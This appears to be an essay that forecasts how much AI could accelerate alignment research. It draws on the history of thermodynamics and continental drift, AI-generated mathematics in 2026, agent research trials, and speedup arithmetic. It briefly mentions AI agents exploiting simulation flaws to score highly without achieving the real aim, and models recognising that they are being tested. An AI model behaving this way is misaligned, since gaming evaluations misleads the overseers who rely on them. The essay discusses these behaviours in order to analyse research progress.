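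Robotics researchers can generate tasks, train a robot and test it entirely in simulation, but they still have to find out whether the results hold for a physical machine. Tomašev and colleagues add that AI agents are particularly good at finding flaws in a simulation that let them score highly without achieving the real aim.

Most alignment experiments belong with computer science because they are done entirely in software. A typical one trains an existing language model further on chosen data, tests it and compares the results with those of an unmodified copy. The main wait is for processors, so its length depends on experimental compute, the computing power researchers can use to test ideas. The AI Scientist, an early automated system for machine-learning research, worked through about 50 ideas in 12 hours, and little in the procedure of an alignment experiment would stop an agent from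 working at a similar rate. The 72-month biomedical project is therefore a poor guide to how long this part of alignment research takes.

Some alignment experiments cannot be run entirely on a computer. To learn whether a human supervisor can catch the errors of a more capable AI system, researchers have to recruit people and give them time to try. Studying how a model behaves over months of public use requires waiting that long. Experiments on more capable models have to wait until someone builds those models.

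Fast experiments can still be poor predictors. Researchers often test a method on today's model to judge how it would work on a stronger one, much as drug companies screen compounds in the lab to judge how they would work in patients. Running 10,000 such tests instead of 100 helps only to the extent that results on today's model correlate with results on the stronger one. Nobody knows how strong that correlation is, and it may differ from one method to the next. Alignment researchers can at least check their predictions on each new model, every few months, while a drug company may wait a decade to learn how good a screen was.

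## Finding new concepts

Running experiments faster helps only when researchers know what to measure, and in a young field they often don't. Having ideas involves at least three kinds of work: solving problems already stated, such as whether a conjecture is true; deciding which problems deserve the effort; and inventing the concepts needed to state problems, as biologists did with the gene. An AI system could be excellent at solving stated problems but poor at inventing concepts, which alignment researchers badly need because they still lack agreed definitions.

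### How energy and entropy took shape

The physicists who created thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, had to do all of this. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked what is the most work an engine could get from heat, and whether another substance might do better than steam. He imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, pumping heat from cold to hot. If any other engine got more work from the same heat, it could drive the ideal engine backwards, return all the heat and have work left over, so the pair would produce work from nothing. Carnot concluded that no engine can get more work from the same heat than the reversible one, and that the reversible engine's output from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures it runs between.

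Carnot accepted the leading theory that heat was a fluid that could not be created or destroyed. In this theory, the fluid drove an engine by flowing from hot to cold, as falling water drives a mill, without being used up. In the 1840s James Joule, a Manchester brewer, used falling weights to turn paddles in water and measured how much the water warmed. A given amount of work always produced about the same amount of heat. This suggested that work could create heat, so Carnot's argument seemed to rest on a false premise.

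William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, heard Joule speak in 1847 and took the conflict seriously, but in 1849 he still treated heat as a conserved fluid. He also wondered what became of the work that heat could have done in an engine when it instead leaks along a metal bar from a furnace to a cold room. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius found a way to keep most of both theories. An engine turns part of its heat into work and passes the rest to the cold body, as Joule's results required. Clausius kept Carnot's limit by giving up the conservation of heat and assuming that heat never passes by itself from a cold body to a hot one.

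Clausius then spent 15 years working out how best to express that assumption as a quantity. Suppose an ideal engine takes 1,000 joules from a body at 500 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and releases waste heat to a body at 300 kelvins. The most work it can do is 1,000 × (1 − 300/500), or 400 joules, which leaves 600 joules for the cold body. Heat divided by temperature stays the same, since 1,000/500 and 600/300 both equal 2. If the 1,000 joules instead flow along a bar to the cold body, the hot body still loses 2 units of this quantity, but the cold body gains 1,000/300, or about 3.33. The total grows by about 1.33 units. Multiplying that increase by 300 kelvins gives 400 joules, the work the engine would have done, which answers Thomson's question. Clausius published the ratio in 1854 and named the quantity entropy in 1865. Thomson and William Rankine had meanwhile given "energy"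 its modern sense.

Those 41 years contain different kinds of delay. Hardly anyone read Carnot's book. Thomson could not find a copy in Paris bookshops in 1845, and Clausius knew the argument only second-hand when he wrote his 1850 paper. An AI assistant that had read everything would have removed that delay. Physicists also lacked persuasive measurements of how work turns into heat until Joule made them, and better reasoning would have shortened that wait only by prompting someone to make the measurements sooner.

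Once Thomson had both results, reconciling them took three years, and the concept of entropy took another 15. Physicists already had most of the facts they needed, but they had to work out which assumption to drop. This was difficult because the assumption was built into their vocabulary. They spoke of the amount of heat a body contained, which makes no sense if heat can turn into work. The LessWrong estimate of the labour spent on thermodynamics suggests that few people were looking, so more searchers might have found the answer sooner. But a thousand searchers who all believed heat was a fluid might have produced only more theories of that fluid. DeBardeleben warns of a similar risk with AI-generated research proposals, which may each look plausible but all depend on one mistaken assumption.

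### Stated problems in mathematics

The strongest evidence that AI can speed up intellectual work comes from mathematics, and it mostly concerns problems people had already stated. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, to which it had posed about 4,000 open problems. The manuscripts form 372 families, which can each include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and most results came from one fixed procedure. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the model usually worked from a single prompt telling it to resolve the problem even if it was open.

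Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9 per cent, but this isn't a success rate because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI also did not release data on which problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes. A benchmark from the research group Epoch AI counts failures as well as successes. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes it as a fixed list of 68 significant open problems that AI systems must prove or disprove within a set budget.

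The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others. In Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, suspects that more errors will turn up. At release, 127 of the 372 families had a machine-checked proof in Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) later reported such proofs for about 42 per cent of the main results.

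A formal proof still needs checking. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version of the proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

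On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five physicists checked the formal version, about a million lines of code, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied it matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

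In a November lecture, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued that October's advances in mathematics had surpassed those of the previous decade. BetaKit (2026) paraphrases this claim and gives no count to support it. The claim is plausible if the measure is famous problems solved. thezvi cites one tally in which the 6 October release alone covers 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. But mathematicians also spent that decade on work that was not on any list of problems. Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze developed condensed mathematics, which replaces the usual definition of a space with one that works better with algebra. A count of solved problems leaves out the new definition. It may also overstate the model's contribution, because people had already found 4,000 questions worth asking.

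### How much invention the proofs contain

Some of the results appear to complete work that people had started. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. On his account, the delay came from a shortage of people able to do the work, as with P versus NP. He sees no such starting point for the other half of the problem, called the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". Guesses like this may soon be out of date. Many mathematicians had expected the Riemann hypothesis to need new ideas. The October release contained only a partial result on it, but the Claude-assisted proof followed by late November.

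The model may also borrow more ideas than its papers cite. In August, OpenAI had published ten other results, which its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes as solutions to long-standing problems or substantial progress on them. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them.

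The best evidence that AI can invent new concepts is a model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that fixing one fixes the other. It states that telling whether nearly all or almost none of the rules can be satisfied at once is, in general, as hard as any problem whose answers a computer can quickly check. Researchers usually attack such claims with a code, a way of writing a value as a long string so that a test can expose a false string by reading only a few symbols. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found that the model had used a strange recursive construction to build a code unlike any of the standard ones.

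People were not far from solving the problem themselves. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone result of their own amid rumours of an AI proof. But the code does seem to be new, and Aaronson says the same of the approach behind a faster method of multiplying matrices. Another proof in the release settled a question about quantum computers that Aaronson had helped to pose, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected. The model evidently did more than fill in details that specialists had already guessed.

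Whether the new code is a new concept depends on what else it can do. Clausius devised entropy for heat engines, and in the 1870s Josiah Willard Gibbs used it to work out which chemical mixtures are stable. Moshkovitz's code may prove just as useful, or it may never appear outside this one proof. She suspects that a more natural code would also work. She called the paper impossible to read without AI help, and had to ask another OpenAI model to gather the paper's scattered claims about what one component achieves.

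Some early evidence suggests that other people can build on AI results. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. By August, according to OpenAI, that work had inspired further developments in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but others can easily check the claim.

Many mathematicians worry that solving problems with AI will leave fewer new concepts behind. Twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, published an open letter in September that more than 8,000 colleagues have since signed. They warned that companies using open problems as benchmarks could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Terence Tao, another medallist, argued in an October lecture that solving problems is only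 a means to broader ends, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

The signatories fear losing the kind of concept that came out of work on fifth-degree equations. In 1824 Niels Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve all of these equations. A few years later Évariste Galois studied the symmetries among an equation's solutions to explain which equations do have such a formula, and so introduced what mathematicians now call a group. Abel had already settled the original question, but physicists and chemists still use Galois's concept. If a machine had printed an unreadable proof of Abel's result in 1800, people might have had less reason to look for groups. They might also have looked sooner, because they would have known the answer and wanted to understand it.

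### Questions that no program can check

An AI agent can use Lean to check a mathematical proof, but in most research no program can check whether the agent has succeeded. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research of this kind. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data given to a type of model that works on tables.

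Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. The original researchers then graded the two resulting papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, doing all the engineering without help. The original researchers said that the agents' candidate hypotheses resembled their own first approaches, and the personas paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality. The agents were more obviously weak at deciding which ideas to keep. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests that could not have settled the matter. On the other project, the agent tried a few signals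 that failed and concluded that no signal of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

Progress in thermodynamics required the opposite habit. Thomson kept both Carnot's theory and Joule's results for several years without knowing how they fitted together. Discarding Carnot's theory at the first sign of conflict would have meant losing the half of it that was right. The agents also had plenty of warning that their work was weak, because another AI system accepted none of their drafts in fifteen rounds of review. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

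Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and had already answered the questions themselves, in their own way. The agents also had only days, while the researchers had taken months. But the agents finished early with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a longer deadline alone would probably not have prevented the failures. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, so the results are best read as applying to mid-2026 systems.

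The weakness could also disappear quickly. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers can reliably judge research, developers could train agents on their judgments. The experiment can't show whether the reviewers are that reliable, because both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### Idea generators and the limits of recombination

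Pal, Sourav and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Native Reinforcement Learning Enables Traceable Scientific Hypothesis Generation through Conceptual Recombination*, trained language models to lay out a materials science problem as a network of causally linked concepts and then draw hypotheses from it. On 100 open-ended questions, these models did 40 to 65 per cent better than the models they were trained from, and their ideas were two to three times as diverse.

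Pal and colleagues also let the system extend its network for as many as 2,000 rounds. According to DeBardeleben, the new concepts stopped getting farther from the starting point after a few hundred rounds. The system kept adding concepts and finding long-range connections among them, but within the area it had already explored.

This plateau is easy to overinterpret because measures of this kind usually place texts with similar meanings close together, and by that standard entropy was close to existing ideas. It is heat divided by temperature, two of the most familiar quantities in the physics of 1850. A system that only recombined familiar terms could have produced the ratio, probably among thousands of useless ones. Clausius recognized that this ratio mattered and gave a reason why.

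Current systems are not good at that kind of selection. DeBardeleben cites a study in which scores based on a model's confidence ranked scientific hypotheses better than a model acting as judge did, but the scores were still far from reliable. The hypotheses had also already been published, which makes them an easier test than new ones. In another study he cites, models trained further on scientific papers produced hypotheses that an AI judge rated as more feasible but less novel.

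### Telling invention from search

Developers could test whether a model can invent concepts by training it only on text written before 1850, giving it the work of Carnot and Joule and the steam measurements of the time, and seeing whether it rejects the idea that heat is conserved. This test wouldn't work on today's leading models, because their training data are full of explanations of entropy. Nobody appears to have published results from such a test for a model as capable as those behind the October proofs.

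The test is hard to do well. Far less text survives from before 1850 than a leading model trains on, so failure might show only that the model was weak. Success could also be misleading if modern text, such as the introduction to a digitised old book, got into the training data. A prompt that asks the model to reconcile Carnot with Joule also reveals Thomson's contribution, which was to notice that the conflict was important. A stricter version would give the model the literature and ask what is wrong with it.

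A more practical version of this test would use unpublished research, because current models could take part. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents the questions but withheld the answers. Another team could withhold the questions too, give the agents only what the original researchers had read at the start, and ask experts whether the agents' questions were as good as the researchers' own.

Judging new concepts might take a long time. In *Terence Tao*, the podcaster Patel notes that Copernicus's circular orbits predicted the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's older system, so a test of immediate accuracy would have rejected the better idea. In *Grant Sanderson*, he suggests that confirming a conceptual breakthrough in mathematics can take a century.

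AI could shorten that wait in mathematics. Researchers could give a model a new concept, such as the code from the Unique Games proof, along with a few hundred open problems the concept was not designed for. They could then give the same model the same problems and computing budget without the concept. If the concept is useful, the model should solve more problems with it. Running the comparison on concepts that people invented would provide a baseline. If concepts from AI systems helped about as much, and took weeks to appear where human ones had taken decades, that would be good evidence that AI speeds up forming concepts as well as searching for proofs.

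Alignment researchers would find this comparison much harder to run. They have few precisely stated problems to try a concept on, partly because they still disagree about what it means for a model to have a goal or to deceive. They would have to test a new definition of deception in another way, for example by checking whether it helps them predict which models will mislead their supervisors in untested situations.

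## Reaching agreement in a research community

Even if somebody found a definition of deception that predicted which models would mislead their supervisors, other researchers would have to accept it before the field could build on it. Correct results have sometimes waited decades for that. Researchers want to see a result repeated. Some lack the training to judge it, and some defer to an eminent colleague who thinks it is wrong. Others never change their minds, so the field moves on only when new people replace them.

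### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. His evidence included coastlines that fit together, matching fossils and rocks on different continents, and signs of ancient climates that did not fit the continents' present latitudes. The main rival theory, that the Earth's crust had wrinkled as the planet cooled and shrank, was already failing. Rock layers in the Alps and the Appalachians had shortened by hundreds of miles, far more than cooling could explain, and physicists had found that radioactive elements heat the Earth from inside. Even so, most geologists did not accept that continents move until the late 1960s.

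The usual explanation for why geologists rejected continental drift is that Wegener could not say what moved the continents. He suggested that they ploughed through the ocean floor, but the English geophysicist Harold Jeffreys objected that so much solid rock would break up on the way, and the US Geological Survey agrees with him. Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, calls the usual explanation false. Geologists debated several mechanisms, including one proposed by Arthur Holmes that scientists now generally accept, in which radioactive heat drives slow currents in the rock beneath the crust.

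Oreskes attributes the resistance to continental drift to geologists' prior commitments, especially in the United States. American geologists thought good science meant weighing several hypotheses against the evidence, and Wegener seemed to have started with his answer. Drift also contradicted a model of how the crust floats that American surveyors had used with great success. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis explained the matching fossils by supposing that narrow land bridges had once linked the continents and then sunk. The fossils were the only evidence for the bridges, but the idea was popular enough to quiet the American debate for two decades.

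Reputation and training also delayed agreement on continental drift. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, Wegener could not get a professorship in Germany, and many speakers at a 1926 New York symposium on his theory were sarcastic to the point of insult. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* notes that few North American geologists worked in the Southern Hemisphere, so they weren't studying the problems that drift explained. In the 1950s British geophysicists began to find support for drift in the magnetism of old rocks, which records where the magnetic poles lay when the rocks formed. Most geologists did not know the technique well enough to appreciate the result, according to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, and disagreement among the specialists gave everyone else a reason to wait.

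Evidence from the ocean floor settled the debate over continental drift. If molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges, hardens and moves outwards, it should record each reversal of the Earth's magnetic field as a stripe parallel to the ridge. The US Navy had paid for sea-floor surveys since the Second World War, so much of the data already existed, and by 1966 researchers had found the stripes. Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* (2017) reprints a report that geologists were still divided in April 1967 over whether the evidence amounted to proof. By the early 1970s plate tectonics was the unifying theory of the earth sciences.

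How much of those five or six decades counts as slow agreement depends on how good the early evidence was. If Oreskes is right that geologists already had enough, they rejected a sound theory for about 40 years. But European geologists were more open to drift than the Americans and did not settle on it before the 1960s either, which suggests that the early evidence was promising but not decisive. Once decisive evidence arrived, agreement took about five years. If so, most of the delay was spent waiting for measurements, although American geologists' commitments probably gave people less reason to seek them.

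An AI assistant could have helped with the training problem by explaining rock magnetism to any geologist who asked, and it might have found the stripes in the Navy's data sooner. It would have helped less with geologists' commitments about method, since a model trained mainly on American geology journals of 1935 might well have rated Wegener's work poorly for its method.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

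The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They then used an algorithm that matches papers by subject to define a small subfield of work related to each paper these researchers had led in their last five years of life, which gave 3,076 subfields.

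To estimate what would have happened if the star had lived, they compared these subfields with 31,142 others around the work of eminent scientists who were still alive. The papers at the centre of each matched pair had appeared in the same journal in the same year and had similar numbers of authors and citations. Azoulay and colleagues measured how the number of papers changed after the star's death, relative to the controls.

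Papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent, which offset the decline within about five years. The increase came mostly from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and they drew on different literature. It was largest among the most cited papers, with those in the top 1 per cent rising by about 38 per cent.

Few of the 452 stars had held positions that would have let them keep rivals out. Three had sat on a government grant panel in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. Outsiders' work rose more where the star had been more eminent, so Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging such a person was enough to put newcomers off. Newcomers also seemed more hesitant where the remaining researchers were a close-knit group, although that difference was not statistically significant.

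"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" gives weaker support to Planck's claim than its title suggests. The study tracks which subjects people chose to work on, not what they believed. Outsiders moved effort from other subjects rather than publishing more overall. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. A forecaster who expects a field to wait a whole generation for its older scientists to retire is probably overestimating this source of delay.

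AI makes it much easier for an outsider to learn a subfield, but the people in this study seem to have held back for a different reason. An AI agent has no career to risk, and a developer could use thousands of them to challenge the leading theory. That would change minds only if people read the results and trusted them more than they trusted the theory's best-known defender.

### More papers and less discussion

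*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, provides the best large-scale evidence on AI and scientific communities. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers relied on AI methods. The papers were published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not and received 4.84 times more citations.

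Hao and colleagues then placed the papers in a mathematical space where similar papers sit close together, and measured how far a sample of papers spread out. AI papers spread out 4.63 per cent less than the others. Papers citing the same earlier work were also 22 per cent less likely to cite each other when that earlier work used AI.

For reaching agreement, the 22 per cent fall in scientists' engagement with one another matters more than the 4.63 per cent fall in the range of topics studied. Researchers settle disputes by answering each other, and two groups that reach opposite conclusions from the same starting point can't do that if neither has read the other's work. Hao and colleagues suggest that the overlap in topics could help with replication, but it can help only if somebody compares the overlapping results.

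These figures don't show what AI did to science over time, because they compare AI papers with other papers from the same fields. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause. Scientists who take up AI may differ from those who don't, although the advantage in output remained in comparisons of people at similar early career stages. Most of the AI papers used older methods such as image classifiers. An agent that reads every paper in a field might cite rivals more thoroughly than people do.

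Narayanan and Kapoor's *Could AI slow science?* gives a reason to expect trouble anyway. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures they collect, progress was constant or slowing. One measure that bears on agreement is the age of the work that wins Nobel Prizes. About 90 per cent of the work that won in 1970 had appeared in the previous 20 years, compared with only about half in 2015. Either great discoveries have become rarer, or scientists now take longer to recognise them.

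They suggest that limited attention is the cause. In a field of 1,000 people who each read 50 papers a year with care, 2,000 new papers a year would get an average of 25 careful readers each. If AI triples the output and nobody reads more, each paper gets about eight. Readers who can't keep up tend to fall back on work that is already famous, so a paper with an unfamiliar idea gets fewer than eight. If so, AI that helps people write papers makes the shortage of attention worse.

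The measures behind this argument are rough. One widely used index scores a paper as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing its predecessors, and AlphaFold was not disruptive by that index. The slowdown also began long before language models, so extending it to AI is a forecast. But other evidence supports the argument. The biomedical researchers who rated possible limits on acceleration ranked the community's ability to absorb new tools highest. Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum, in *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, describe a peer review system already struggling with rising submissions. They cite a 2025 survey in which 58 per cent of researchers used AI tools, up from 37 per cent a year earlier, but only 27 per cent thought they had adequate training in them.

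AI could also make it easier to check published results, which is often done poorly now. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data and code, and 93 per cent did not. They also count more than 600 papers in 30 fields with errors caused by machine learning. They think AI agents that rerun published analyses could help, and have built tests to encourage developers to make them. Alignment research is well suited to this because an agent can repeat within hours an experiment that runs entirely on a computer. But the agent needs access to the same model, and companies keep the weights of many leading models private. Even when a rerun gives the same numbers, researchers can still disagree about whether the experiment measured deception.

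### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians can settle arguments more reliably than other researchers by writing the proof in a formal language such as Lean and having a machine check it. Readers have to trust the kernel, the small program inside Lean that does the checking, but not the author, so it doesn't matter whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof.

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture shows how much refereeing formal verification can save. The conjecture is that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was right. Hales then organised a project to write the whole argument in formal languages that a computer can check, which took until 2014.

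AI systems now do that writing. The physicists who checked the formal version of OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof were satisfied about two weeks after the announcement, whereas agreement on the earlier famous proof took sixteen years. This suggests that this kind of agreement has become much faster, although the comparison is not controlled.

People still have to check the formal statement, decide whether the result is important, and understand it well enough to use it elsewhere. The volume of AI-written mathematics makes this harder. Even so, mathematicians can agree that a theorem is true, because they usually agree on the definitions beforehand.

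Alignment researchers mostly don't reach agreement, and formal proof would not easily settle their disputes. An engineer could prove that a program never sends an email without a valid approval code, because every term in that claim has a precise meaning. To prove that a model never deceives its users, someone would first have to define deception formally, and researchers who disagree about the concept would also disagree about the definition. A proof also covers only what its author described. The email program could satisfy its theorem while its messages persuaded a tired employee to approve everything.

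### Benchmarks

Machine learning researchers found another quick way to settle arguments. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, contrast it with "organic evaluation", their term for how most sciences judge results. Three to five reviewers decide whether a paper is published, and then the rest of the field adopts or ignores the result over months or years, without a formal verdict. Researchers weigh accuracy against simplicity, cost, explanatory value and many other criteria.

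From the 1950s to the 1980s, AI researchers had many theories of how to make a machine think and, according to Koch and Peterson, split into unproductively tribal camps. After funders lost patience in the 1980s, the US government pushed the field towards benchmarking, in which everyone works on the same task with the same example data and is ranked by a single number, usually predictive accuracy.

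The contest built on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shows how quickly a shared test can end an old dispute. Researchers had argued about neural networks for decades. In 2012 a neural network failed to find the right label in five guesses for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Within about two years nearly all the leading entrants used neural networks. Geologists had no such test for most of the argument over continental drift, because no single score could rank Wegener's theory against land bridges.

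Koch and Peterson argue that this speed had a downside, because the field narrowed to one approach, ever-larger neural networks. Ideas that score badly at first get little attention, and accuracy benchmarks don't measure other values, such as whether anyone can explain what a system does. As a result, part of alignment researchers' work is now trying to understand the internals of systems that became dominant because nobody was scoring how understandable they were.

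A shared benchmark for alignment would let researchers agree quickly on which method scored best. If it tested for the wrong thing, they would settle on the wrong method just as quickly, and developers would have a commercial reason to train for the score. The risk is greater than with a benchmark of photographs, because a model may recognise that it is being tested.

### Whose agreement alignment needs

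Geologists could take a long time to agree about continental drift because nobody had to act on it. AI developers have to decide whether to train and release a system, and a handful of companies make most of those decisions for the most capable models. One view is therefore that alignment needs agreement only among those companies and their regulators, perhaps a few hundred people, and that the time a whole discipline takes to agree is irrelevant.

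Medicine supports this view. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors used it for decades before John Vane worked out in 1971 that it relieves pain by blocking the body's production of substances called prostaglandins. Koch and Peterson make a related point about microbiology, where researchers can argue about a bacterium for years but want a clear and timely test once a treatment depends on it. A few hundred people can also share confidential results, meet every week and commit in advance to a rule for stopping, which a whole discipline can't do. If agents rerun the key experiments for them, they might agree within months.

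The American geologists are the first reason to think the whole discipline is needed. They were numerous, competent and largely in agreement, and they were wrong partly because they shared the same standards and the same successful model. The staff of a few AI companies have similar training, use similar methods and have a financial interest in the answer. Azoulay and colleagues found that influential work grew after a star scientist died, and that the growth came largely from outsiders who drew on other literature. A small group could therefore reach a false consensus more easily, and with a sufficiently capable system it might not get a chance to correct its mistake.

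Regulators don't resolve disagreements among researchers by themselves, because most are not alignment researchers and have to rely on experts. If the experts disagree, a regulator is in much the same position as a geologist in 1955 looking at measurements of rock magnetism. Regulators also need clear signals, which encourages them to use benchmarks, including bad ones.

Aspirin is a good guide only where people can judge by results. Doctors could see whether a headache went away, and a patient who reacted badly did not endanger everyone else. Similarly, agreement among developers and regulators is probably enough for systems whose failures are limited and visible. If a system could do irreversible damage the first time it failed, they would have to rely on a theory of how it will behave. They would have good reason to want that theory to survive criticism from people who don't work for them,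 and that takes longer.

The sea-floor stripes suggest a way to reach agreement sooner. The prediction was specific enough that supporters and opponents of drift could check it against the same data, and opponents conceded soon after it came true. Alignment researchers who disagree could do the same by writing down, before a new model appears, what result each side would accept as evidence against its own view. AI agents could run the test within days of the model's release. The researchers would still have to find a prediction that both sides accept, and they could test it only on a model that was safe to build.

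## How speedups of single stages combine into a speedup of a whole field

An AI agent that runs a decisive test within days shortens only one part of reaching agreement. To estimate when a whole field will mature, a forecaster needs a rule for combining such partial speedups.

### Stages in sequence

If each stage has to finish before the next begins, the forecaster divides each stage's old duration by its speedup and adds up the results:

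new duration = T₁/s₁ + T₂/s₂ + T₃/s₃ + …

Here T is how long a stage used to take and s is its speedup. Take an invented field that needed 50 years to mature:

| Stage | Old duration (years) | Speedup | New duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Experiments | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Concepts | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Agreement | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Whole field | 50 | 2.9 | 17 |

The average of the four speedups is 3.75, and weighting them by the years each stage took gives about 4.2. Both overstate the field's actual speedup of 2.9, because instruments and agreement, the stages that sped up least, now take 11 of the remaining 17 years.

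Even if experiments and concepts took no time, the field would still need those 11 years for instruments and agreement. To mature ten times faster, in five years, it would also have to cut the original 22 years for those two stages by a factor of at least 4.4. Doubling the speedup of experiments from 8 to 16 would save only one year, while raising the speedup of agreement from 2 to 3 would save 1.7.

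Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to AI that writes the code describing a computer chip. If writing takes a fifth of a project and AI does it 20 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.235 times faster. Even instant writing would make it only 1.25 times faster. The paper stresses that the one-fifth share is an assumption, and that it changes once agents also help with specifying, debugging and verifying the chip. Anyone who applies the rule to history makes a similar assumption about which stages AI can help with.

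A stage can also include waits that cannot be shortened. Hebenstreit and colleagues note that automation is limited by how fast enzymes work and proteins fold. If three of the 16 years of experiments were spent on such waits, the eightfold speedup would apply only to the other 13. The stage would take 4.6 years instead of two, and the speedup for the whole field would drop to about 2.5-fold.

### When stages overlap or repeat

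Stages in real fields often overlap. If the researchers in the invented field had run experiments and worked out concepts at the same time once they had their instruments, the field would have taken 38 years before AI and 15 with it, also a speedup of about 2.5 times. Experiments would have taken longer than concepts before AI, but not once they were sped up fourfold, so speeding them up further would not shorten the total.

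AI could also make more of the stages overlap. If agents reran every result as it came out, researchers could settle their disagreements during the experiments instead of after them. In the 17-year version of the field, the five years spent reaching agreement would then fit inside the six years of experiments and concepts. The total would fall to 12 years, a 4.2-fold gain, without any stage getting faster.

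Researchers also return to earlier stages. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing, and note that a scientist working on a design may learn something that makes her change the question. Suppose the invented field went through four rounds of experiments and concepts, each taking seven years, and AI shortens each round to a year and a half. If better judgement halves the number of rounds to two, the field matures in 14 years. If cheap experiments lead researchers to double it to eight, the field takes 23 years, and the speedup falls to a factor of 2.2.

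A speedup in one stage can also slow another. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of medical trials, which may take longer to reach a reliable result as AI gets better at designing treatments for narrow groups of patients, because each trial has fewer people to recruit from. A flood of AI-written papers could similarly slow agreement. If agreement in the invented field took 15 years instead of five, the total would be 27 years, and the overall speedup would be only 1.9-fold.

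### More workers and calendar time

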